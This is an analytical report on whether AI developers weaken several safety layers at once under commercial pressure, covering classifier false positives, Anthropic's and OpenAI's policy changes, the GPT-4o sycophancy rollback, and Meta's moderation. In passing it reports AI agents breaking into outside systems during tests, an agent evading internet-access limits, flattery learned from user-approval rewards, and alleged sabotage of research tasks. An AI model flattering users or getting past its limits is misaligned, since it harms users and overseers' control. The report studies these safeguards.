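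Opus 5 is a different model, so Anthropic had not simply loosened Fable 5's filter. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning them into attacks, and that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. An attacker therefore gains less when the filter misses a harmful request. A less dangerous model helps compensate for the looser filter here, rather than a stronger safeguard. It compensates least when the task is finding vulnerabilities in source code, which the model does well and the filter no longer blocks.

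#### The biology update of August

On 7 August, Anthropic changed Fable 5 itself. It had rewritten the list of permitted and restricted subjects used to train the biology classifier, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Users could expect answers about laboratory results, symptoms and school-level biology, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecule design would still not reach Fable 5.

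Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no miss rate, which is needed to judge how much the classifier improved. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10% of harmless biology questions and had a d of 2.5 in the bell-curve model. It would have missed 11% of harmful ones. Cutting false positives by 85% by changing only the threshold would raise misses to 37%. Keeping misses at 11% would require a d of about 3.4. A rewritten list and new training data could have achieved that, but the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether they did.

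A less noticed change accompanied the update. In June, biology requests that the classifier stopped went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to Opus 5, a generally stronger model. Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user with biology as much as Fable 5 can. Still, the filter was stopping fewer requests, and a more capable model was answering the ones it stopped.

#### Fable 5.1 and the meaning of a false positive

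Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. According to its system card, the safeguards have a wider safety margin for computer security because the model is more capable, but they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

A change in definition may explain how a wider safety margin could come with fewer false positives. The margin consists of harmless requests that the developer blocks on purpose. This system card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which would leave out these requests. In the August announcement, Anthropic had counted low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. Under the narrower definition, a company could refuse more harmless requests in total and truthfully report fewer false positives. Comparisons between versions are unreliable unless the developer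 uses one definition throughout.

### Looser filters for verified customers

Anthropic has also responded to complaints by checking who its customers are. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, offers security professionals classifiers that block less. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and adopt security measures, which are stricter at higher levels of access. For the highest level, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. By default, customers must also let Anthropic keep their data and allow human review of what the automated systems flag.

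The filter blocks less, but Anthropic deliberately compensates by checking who is asking and keeping the ability to examine what they did. Checks on the person may also separate defenders from attackers better than any classifier based only on the text of a request.

Some customers get the looser filter without all of the safeguards meant to compensate for it. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days. By October, some organisations had exemptions from that rule and could join the programme without Anthropic keeping any of their data. The system does not yet support human review of flags on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, where the programme is open only to organisations with an exemption.

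For these organisations, three protections are looser at once: the classifiers block less, Anthropic stores no traffic, and on Bedrock nobody at Anthropic reviews the flags. An intruder who stole an employee's access would face a more permissive filter and leave Anthropic little to examine afterwards. This is the closest case in the public record of 2026 to safeguards loosening together, and it applies to a small group that Anthropic has vetted and holds to security rules. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. That suggests Anthropic was responding to business customers who did not want to hand over their records, although it does not give this as the reason.

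### OpenAI's promise to adults and its account bans

Complaints about over-refusal have also reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October 2025, he wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users with mental-health problems, and acknowledged that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said that the company now had better tools for the serious cases and could relax the restrictions for most users, and that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December. According to press reports, OpenAI postponed that launch to early 2026, then postponed it again in March.

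Altman explicitly presented age checks and better handling of people in distress as offsetting the risks of a looser model. A careful developer would follow the order he proposed, provided that the new tools worked. The erotica plan stalled before OpenAI completed it, so it shows only what pressure led an executive to promise. It also concerned content for adults, not help with weapons or cyberattacks.

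In November 2026, users complained of losing their accounts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, claimed to have lost an account after taking apart the software of Samsung televisions. OpenAI had reportedly cited a breach of its cyber abuse rules. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that nobody should lose an account merely for reverse engineering (working out how a finished product functions). He called the blocks largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw the line, and said OpenAI was fixing them.

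Nobody has independently confirmed the user's story. If it is accurate, the error was in account enforcement, which harms a customer much more than one refused answer does. Fixing it would loosen enforcement, at least for this kind of work. Gogineni did not say whether OpenAI would change the rule for bans, the classifier that flags accounts or the model's own refusals. If OpenAI uses the same classifier for blocks and bans, correcting it would loosen both.

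Users of Claude Code reported similar refusals when they tried to turn compiled programs back into readable code. Matt Brown, a security consultant, said such restrictions were encouraging him to buy hardware and run openly available models himself. He had already used one, GLM 5.3, to find hidden commands in a gas monitor. A developer that loses a customer this way loses the revenue and can no longer filter or review that customer's requests.

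### The reported tightening of Gemini

The evidence against Google is much weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) claims that a late-August update to the Gemini app made its filters block harmless fiction and even a question about formatting a document. The article relies on forum posts and user reviews, and the release notes it quotes mention no change to filters. It also dates one of its main sources to both 9 August and 9 September, and the later date is a day after the article was published.

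Its most striking figure, which it attributes to the app-tracking site MWM, is a fall in the app's Google Play rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Even if every new reviewer gave one star, those reviews would need about 22% of the total weight to lower the average that much. Two weeks of reviews are unlikely to carry that much weight for a very popular app, unless the store counts recent reviews heavily or MWM measured only those. The rating also doesn't show whether users were angry about refusals or about lost conversations, since the same users reported both.

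If the reports are right, the filters became worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. In 26 tests, one user found that they blocked ordinary creative writing but still let through explicit images. Moving a threshold alone would not increase both kinds of error. Developers also reported that Google's AI Studio erased answers even when they had switched off its adjustable safety filters, which would mean a change affected more than one product. This evidence shows that some users complained, but not that Google tightened anything.

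### Did the layers loosen together?

Anthropic's record offers some support for the claim. Between August and October 2026, the company narrowed its biology filter, reported fewer false positives in its cyber filter, and let some business customers combine looser classifiers with an exemption from data retention. These changes followed several months of complaints about false positives and stored data.

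However, whether Anthropic loosened its safeguards depends on the starting point. They were looser than in June, when Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question, but considerably stricter than with Opus 4.6, which had no blocking filter for cyber requests. The models also became more capable over the same months, so even an unchanged filter would have had more dangerous answers to block. In the two clearest cases on record of safeguards changing together, at the launch of Fable 5 and after the government's order, they became stricter.

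Another fair objection is that many of the looser settings corrected real mistakes. No one is safer when a filter stops a student from learning what a prion is, and banning someone merely for taking apart a television's software would protect nobody either. Anthropic had said at the launch that it meant to reduce such errors, so the August update carried out an existing plan. Complaints may have affected its timing, but they cannot have been the only reason for it.

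Anthropic's own account of its safety margin is a reason to be careful with this objection. The company blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless because many jailbreaks move the boundary only a little. A jailbreak that obtains something harmless when the margin is wide may obtain something dangerous when it is narrow. Some false positives are therefore part of the protection, and removing them weakens it unless the classifier has become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says its classifier improved in this way in August, which is plausible, since its researchers had published such gains before.

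If the compensation account is right, a developer should loosen one layer only after another has improved. The verification programme broadly fits this account because it checks identity before granting access. The August update fits neither account well, because Anthropic says it improved the same classifier that it made less strict. The data-retention exemptions fit least, unless vetting the organisation makes up for both the looser filter and the missing records. None of the announcements reports a test of all the layers together before and after the change, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone worked out the combined effect.

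The main gap in the evidence is that developers rarely publish their thresholds. Anthropic discloses more than most, which is partly why it appears so often in this history, but it does not give the score at which a classifier blocks, the number of flags that reach a reviewer, or how the August classifier's miss rate compares with its predecessor's. A developer could raise a classifier's threshold and shorten its review queue in the same week, and customers would notice only fewer refusals. The blank cells in the last column of the table below therefore reflect missing information, and undisclosed changes may have occurred in some of those cases.

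| Product and date | Complaint | Layer changed | Direction | Stated reason | Other layers at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 successors, 2024 | Harmless requests refused | Refusal training | Looser | Fewer unnecessary refusals | Meta offered an optional filter |
| ChatGPT for adults, October 2025 | Too restrictive for most users | The model's content rules | Looser (promised); erotica postponed | Better tools for serious cases | Age checks promised |
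| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Legitimate coding and research blocked | Classifier | Tighter, before the complaints | Preventing misuse | Not known |
| Fable 5 launch, June 2026 | Biology and security questions sent to a weaker model | Classifiers | Tighter, before the complaints | Safe and quick release | 30-day data retention added; more safeguards staff |
| Fable 5 limits on AI research, June 2026 | Secretly weakened answers | Hidden limits, replaced by a visible filter | Restriction kept; more false positives expected | Wrong trade-off on visibility | Not known |
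| Fable 5 return, July 2026 | Government concern about a jailbreak | Cyber classifier | Tighter | Blocking the reported technique | More outside testing and monitoring of jailbreaks |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Fable 5's filters too strict | Classifiers | Looser than Fable 5's | Weaker at writing attacks | No direct training on offensive tasks |
| Fable 5 biology, August 2026 | Everyday health and biology questions blocked | Biology classifier | Looser | Better separation of harmless requests | Blocked requests go to a stronger model |
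| Gemini app, August 2026 (unconfirmed) | Fiction and routine questions blocked | Filters | Tighter, if the reports are right | None found in the release notes | AI Studio reportedly affected |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Too many false positives | Cyber classifier | Wider margin, fewer unintended blocks | A more capable model | Not known |
| Claude for verified security staff, October 2026 | Professional work blocked | Classifiers | Looser for approved users | Helping defenders | Identity checks added; some customers exempt from data retention |
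| Claude on long research tasks, November 2026 | Alleged sabotage | The main model's behaviour | Correction promised | Excessive caution | Not known |
| Codex, November 2026 | Account lost over reverse engineering | Account enforcement | Looser (promised) | Largely accidental blocks | Not known |

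## Revenue and growth targets in decisions about safeguards

When a developer announces a looser safeguard, it usually gives a reason but doesn't say who argued for the change or what else they wanted. Company documents, lawsuits and reporting on internal meetings supply some of this information, but their reliability varies. A mistake that a company admits in its own name is documented. Employees who talk to reporters anonymously may be right, but readers cannot check what they left out. A legal complaint gives one side's case before a court has tested it.

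Material gathered by reporters and lawyers can show that a revenue or growth target was in place when somebody made a decision. It cannot show how often targets decide the outcome, because reporters and lawyers look for decisions that ended badly. Suppose sales arguments came up in all 100 of a company's launch decisions and settled five of them. A reporter who found those five could have written the same article if sales arguments had settled fifty.

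### User approval in GPT-4o's training and review

The clearest case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

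During the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model towards the answers with higher scores. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

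A simplified version of the reward shows how little it might take:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users score the flattering one three points higher. If user scores have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours the candid answer when w is 0.2 and the flattering one when w is 0.3, with the switch at 0.25. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

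OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

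User approval therefore weakened two safeguards, the model's training and the review before release. Popov and Littlewood's work on shared tests helps explain why the review did not catch the failure in training. A test of whether users are pleased is badly suited to finding a fault caused by training a model to please them. However, nobody had moved a classifier's threshold or told the model to refuse less, and OpenAI mentions no revenue target in its account. User approval is also a reasonable measure of whether a product is useful.

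The evidence for a growth target comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that users of the winning version were more likely to come back each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had thought this version seemed off, and three employees said the team had opened a channel to discuss the flattery. These details come largely from unnamed sources, but OpenAI's own account agrees on the main point, that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

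OpenAI's withdrawal was only partial. It went back to its March version, even though Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then tightened both safeguards. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It does not say how many of these updates testers had doubted, or whether their doubts had ever stopped an update, so we cannot tell from the April case how often user data outweighs testers' doubts.

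### The growth target of October 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, but some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four employees with access to the message. He reportedly wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

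If the employees are right, the head of the product knew that a safer model was hurting growth and set a growth target anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report an instruction to loosen any safeguard. They connect the target with an effort to make ChatGPT friendlier, including a choice of personalities and the relaxation that Altman promised that month. These changes affect one layer of safeguards, the main model's behaviour. OpenAI was tightening other layers at the time. It had begun searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, it could alert parents, and an October update was meant to recognise distress better. The compensation account predicts this combination of loosening one layer and strengthening others, but nobody has published a test of whether the new protections made up for the friendlier model.

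A target for daily users can still distort decisions, because the people most at risk barely affect the count. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of them stopped using it, the number of users would fall by at most 0.22%, less than a twentieth of the increase sought in the memo. A manager who watched only that number could not tell whether a change had helped or harmed these users. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users, so encouraging frequent use might also add to the risk. That finding is a correlation, though, and unhappy people may simply use chatbots more.

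OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's attention to returning users, saying that people come back to a product they find useful. The company has also acted against the wishes of its most devoted users. According to Fortune (2026), it scheduled GPT-4o's final retirement for February 2026 despite their protests. It had kept the model once before after an outcry. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Disappointing so few customers did OpenAI little harm, so the decision is better evidence that complaints have limited influence than that the company is willing to miss a growth target.

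### Self-harm rules in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm to keep people talking to ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates the amended complaint to 22 October.

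OpenAI's changes to its rules on self-harm are documented in its own written guidance. In July 2022, OpenAI told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm, according to guidance quoted by TIME. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage or enable self-harm. It also told the model to urge people to seek support and to give them crisis service details where appropriate, Futurism reports. In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of prohibited subjects to the risky situations that call for extra care.

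The motive is an allegation by the lawyers, who contend that OpenAI had come to see refusals as an interruption that weakened users' attachment and shortened their time on the platform. They make a similar claim about the review of GPT-4o. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the original complaint accused Altman of bringing the model's launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". In the amended version, the lawyers add that unnamed executives overrode recommendations to delay and unnamed investors pressed for speed.

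Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family also accuses OpenAI of leaving its other safeguards unused. They say the company could detect and stop dangerous conversations and pass them to human reviewers, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI's investigators at the time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search for signs of distress.

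If all of this is true, every layer was weak on self-harm, and OpenAI loosened two of them in the same month for the same commercial reason, by changing the refusal rule and cutting short the review before launch. That would be the strongest example of correlated weakening in any developer's record. The remaining layers, a filter and a review queue, fit the claim less well because OpenAI had never applied them to self-harm and so could not have loosened them.

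OpenAI could have had a good reason for changing the rule. A flat refusal gives a suicidal person no help, and the 2024 rule resembles OpenAI's later training for safe partial answers. By the lawyers' own account, the model broke the part of the new rule that forbade enabling self-harm, so better compliance might have protected Adam. But OpenAI acknowledged after the lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The new rule therefore depended on safeguards that were least reliable in the long conversations where users most needed them, and forbidding the model to end a conversation was likely to make long ones more common.

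The lawyers also say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February change. One person's record cannot show how much of the increase came from the new rule and how much from a worsening crisis.

### Shorter testing and the dispute over Grok

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with several months in the past. It cited unnamed people familiar with the testing, some of whom blamed competition for the hurry. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

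The report concerns a single layer, the review before release. That layer is also where a developer finds out how well the others work, so shortening it can leave weak refusal training or a leaky classifier undetected. If testers need m days on average to find a particular weakness, and could find it at any moment with equal chance, the probability that they miss it in T days is

probability of missing it = e^(−T/m).

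With m = 20, they miss the weakness 0.7% of the time in 100 days of testing and 78% of the time in five days. If automation made the search 20 times as fast, the five-day figure would fall to 0.7%. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on how much faster its tests became at finding new problems, rather than at repeating checks for old ones.

Reports about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describe more open resistance to safeguards. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, news organisations citing unnamed sources reported that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. The reports concern limits on one product's images and do not establish whether the resistance affected the model's training, its filters or both. They are also weak evidence about revenue, because Musk has for years publicly objected to what he considers censorship and might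 have opposed the limits even if they had cost xAI nothing. xAI tightened the limits that month, after governments in several countries objected.

### Written permission to loosen

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set out in advance when competition may affect their safety standards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

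The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the requirements cover a model's safeguards as a whole, so a single decision under the clause could loosen several layers.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier retreat from it. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third, but in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its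 current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*, and still describes it as a way to add safeguards as models become more powerful.

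The 2026 change directly affects one layer, the review that decides whether a model may go ahead. It matters to the other layers because a pause is the developer's fallback when refusal training and classifiers are not good enough. Without the pledge to pause, development can continue while those safeguards are still inadequate.

Both policies make a company's standards depend on what its competitors do. If a rival loosens its safeguards, OpenAI has a reason to loosen several of its own, and if a rival catches up, Anthropic loses its reason to pause. Safeguards could then weaken from one company to the next, as well as from one layer to the next. However, OpenAI may never use the clause, and it promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to find out if it does. A conditional promise that a company keeps may also protect people better than an absolute one that it quietly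 abandons.

### Decisions that gave up revenue in 2026

The two companies also made several decisions in 2026 that delayed products or restricted sales. OpenAI described its August pause and the limits on Astra in *Path to Astra* and related announcements, and Anthropic described its own pause in a post of 31 August. Press reports revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* says OpenAI stopped the launch, planned for October, for safety reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations.

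| Decision | What came before it | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US export controls | More than two weeks of sales |
| OpenAI pauses training aimed at deployment for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Training time |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks and halts outside cyber evaluations, August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Training time |
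| OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, September | Astra had reached the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework | Sales of those abilities to most customers |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool-using work with its most capable models, September | An agent had got round limits on internet access during training | Training time and internal use |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | A launch planned for October |

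Five of the six decisions followed an incident or the company's own tests, and the sixth followed action by a regulator. On the public record, no customer's demand for more safety led to any of them. Business customers can also make it harder to withdraw a model. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that measures like the June controls could damage its reputation with customers. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, the technology chief of a software firm recalls that teams without a substitute "had to scramble" when Anthropic switched the models off. A sales team could cite that experience to argue against the next pause.

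Some of these decisions coincided with the tightening of several layers at once, as when OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. If developers tighten everything after an incident and gradually relax it while nothing goes wrong, their safeguards will alternate between strict and loose, as in the model with two false-positive limits. The 2026 record documents the tightening well but is too short to show whether a gradual relaxation follows.

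Most of the pauses also dealt with what the companies' own agents did during training and testing, not with over-refusal. Stricter control there does not annoy paying customers. The limits on Astra's cyber features are the closest match to the filters users complain about, because they keep a valuable ability from people who would pay for it. But OpenAI imposed them on a new product, which is easier than taking away something customers already use.

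A company can call for restraint but define it narrowly, as Anthropic did in September. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the pace at which models improve. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Dagens PS, citing Reuters, describes as an answer to the success of Astra. Anthropic said its call concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which current safeguards would not be enough. The distinction is coherent, and it also left the company free to sell its newest product.

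### What Anthropic tells investors

OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman has since signalled that the company will not go ahead while safety risks are growing. Reporters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September, and the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. A finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out that long lists are common, so a warning does not mean the company expects the event to happen.

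*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft IPO filing described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and as competing with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. A longer review before release would therefore delay the revenue from a new model. Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in the draft, but it said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It also said it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems.

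Anthropic acknowledges that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says classifiers and monitoring may be circumvented, become outdated or be switched off by accident, and that customer checks vary with how people reach the models. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company as warning that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic lists the risks to review, classifiers and identity checks separately, however, and none of these accounts mentions a warning that commercial pressure could weaken all three together.

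#### Prepaid computing and the price of a refusal

Anthropic's contracts for computing power may strengthen the pressure from false positives. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion over the coming years "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic's revenue, however, depends mainly on how much customers use its models.

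Suppose a customer would pay 20 cents for an answer that takes 10 cents of computing. If Anthropic paid for computing as it used it, wrongly refusing the request would cost it 10 cents of profit. If it had already paid for the computing and the capacity sat idle, the refusal would cost it the full 20 cents. The loss is smaller when capacity is short, because another customer can use the computing that the refusal saved. Slow growth can leave capacity idle, so it makes each wrong refusal more expensive while also making managers anxious about revenue.

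The cost of running classifiers can also be compared with the company's profit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited by thezvi. Suppose that running the models, classifiers included, took half of that revenue. If classifiers added 23.7% to the computing for every answer, as Anthropic's first deployable version did, they would cost about $1.6 billion a quarter, almost as much as the whole margin. At the 1% added by its later system, they would cost about $83 million. The real sums would be smaller, because Anthropic does not run the same classifiers on all its traffic, but the calculation suggests how much financial pressure a cheaper design can remove.

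Anthropic is in little danger of running out of money soon. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and thezvi considers the business profitable. Rasmussen's picture of a firm pushed away from bankruptcy therefore fits poorly for now. The pressure comes more from the growth that Anthropic has promised to pay for. NDTV Profit reports Anthropic's own warning that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

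#### Large customers and a slow quarter

A few customers have considerable influence over that growth. ITPro reports that two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the Los Angeles Times adds that neither had a long-term contract. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together provided about a quarter, and none provided more than 10%. A customer of that size can ask for an exemption from a filter or a data-retention rule and expect senior managers to listen. Individual users matter too. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude persuade their employers to buy it. If our nurse gives up on the chatbot after a wrongful refusal, the company may lose the hospital's business as well as the nurse's subscription.

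The third quarter is a rough test of whether slow growth loosens safeguards. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% that quarter, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards. The causes he lists include customers' dislike of several recent models, competition from Astra, and the data-retention rule on Fable, which he says Anthropic discusses in the filing. Anthropic's narrower biology filter, its reported fall in cyber false positives and its exemptions from data retention all date from that quarter or the following month.

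Correlated weakening would produce this timing, but the timing is not strong evidence for it, because Anthropic announced its plan to reduce Fable 5's false positives in June, before the slow quarter began. Of these changes, the retention exemptions are the most likely to have had a commercial motive, because the retention rule was both a safeguard and an obstacle to sales. Nobody has published an internal document connecting the exemptions to a revenue target.

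#### Who can resist the pressure

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Managers may therefore keep a safeguard that costs money, but this duty does not specify how much money they should give up for it. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company generally appoints most of the directors. The founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and thezvi reads the filing as allowing them, with the employees, to overrule the trust.

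New investors therefore can't outvote the founders and demand looser filters. But they can still sell their shares, and if that lowered the share price, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff partly in stock. This would put pressure on the founders even if nobody mentioned safeguards.

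## Evidence from outside language models: Meta's moderation filters and the Bhopal plant

AI developers rarely publish their thresholds, let alone data on the harm that follows when they change one. Fuller records exist for two companies in other industries. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its content filters in January 2025 and has since reported its wrongful removals and how much harmful content people see. At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, several protections were out of use when gas leaked one night in December 1984, and the reasons for most of them are on record.

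### One announcement, several looser layers

Facebook's protections resemble a chatbot's. Written rules define what people may post, automated filters look for violations, people review doubtful cases, and the ranking system can show a suspect post to fewer users.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change in a video transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. The filters had searched for every kind of violation. They would now focus on illegal and severe ones, and Meta would act on the rest only after a user reported a post. Meta would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material as a result.

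Meta changed other protections in the same week. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes a blog post in which Meta said it was ending most demotions and requiring greater confidence for the rest. Meta also relaxed its hate-speech rules and ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. One decision at the top therefore loosened the rules, the filters and the demotions together, as correlated weakening predicts.

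The motive fits less well, because Zuckerberg may have acted for political reasons as much as commercial ones. His main argument was that the filters took down too many harmless posts, which is the same complaint users make about over-refusal. But *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that he also named recent elections as a catalyst.

Human review became looser, although the change sounds stricter. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began to require several layers of review before some removals. If every layer has to agree to a removal, a post stays up whenever one layer clears it. Misses can then rise while wrongful removals fall, as in a cascade of classifiers.

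### What Meta reported afterwards

Meta estimates "prevalence", the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. A prevalence of 0.09% means nine views in every 10,000. The table combines Meta's reports from 2025 and 2026.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Bullying on Facebook | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 or 2 in every 10 removals | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | |
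| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% | More bullying posts in March; more violent posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Roughly steady | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Up to 1 in 10 removals on Facebook worldwide | Increased | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
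| End of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief software fault | Roughly steady | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| Spring 2026 | About 9 in 100 removals on Facebook worldwide | Roughly steady | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

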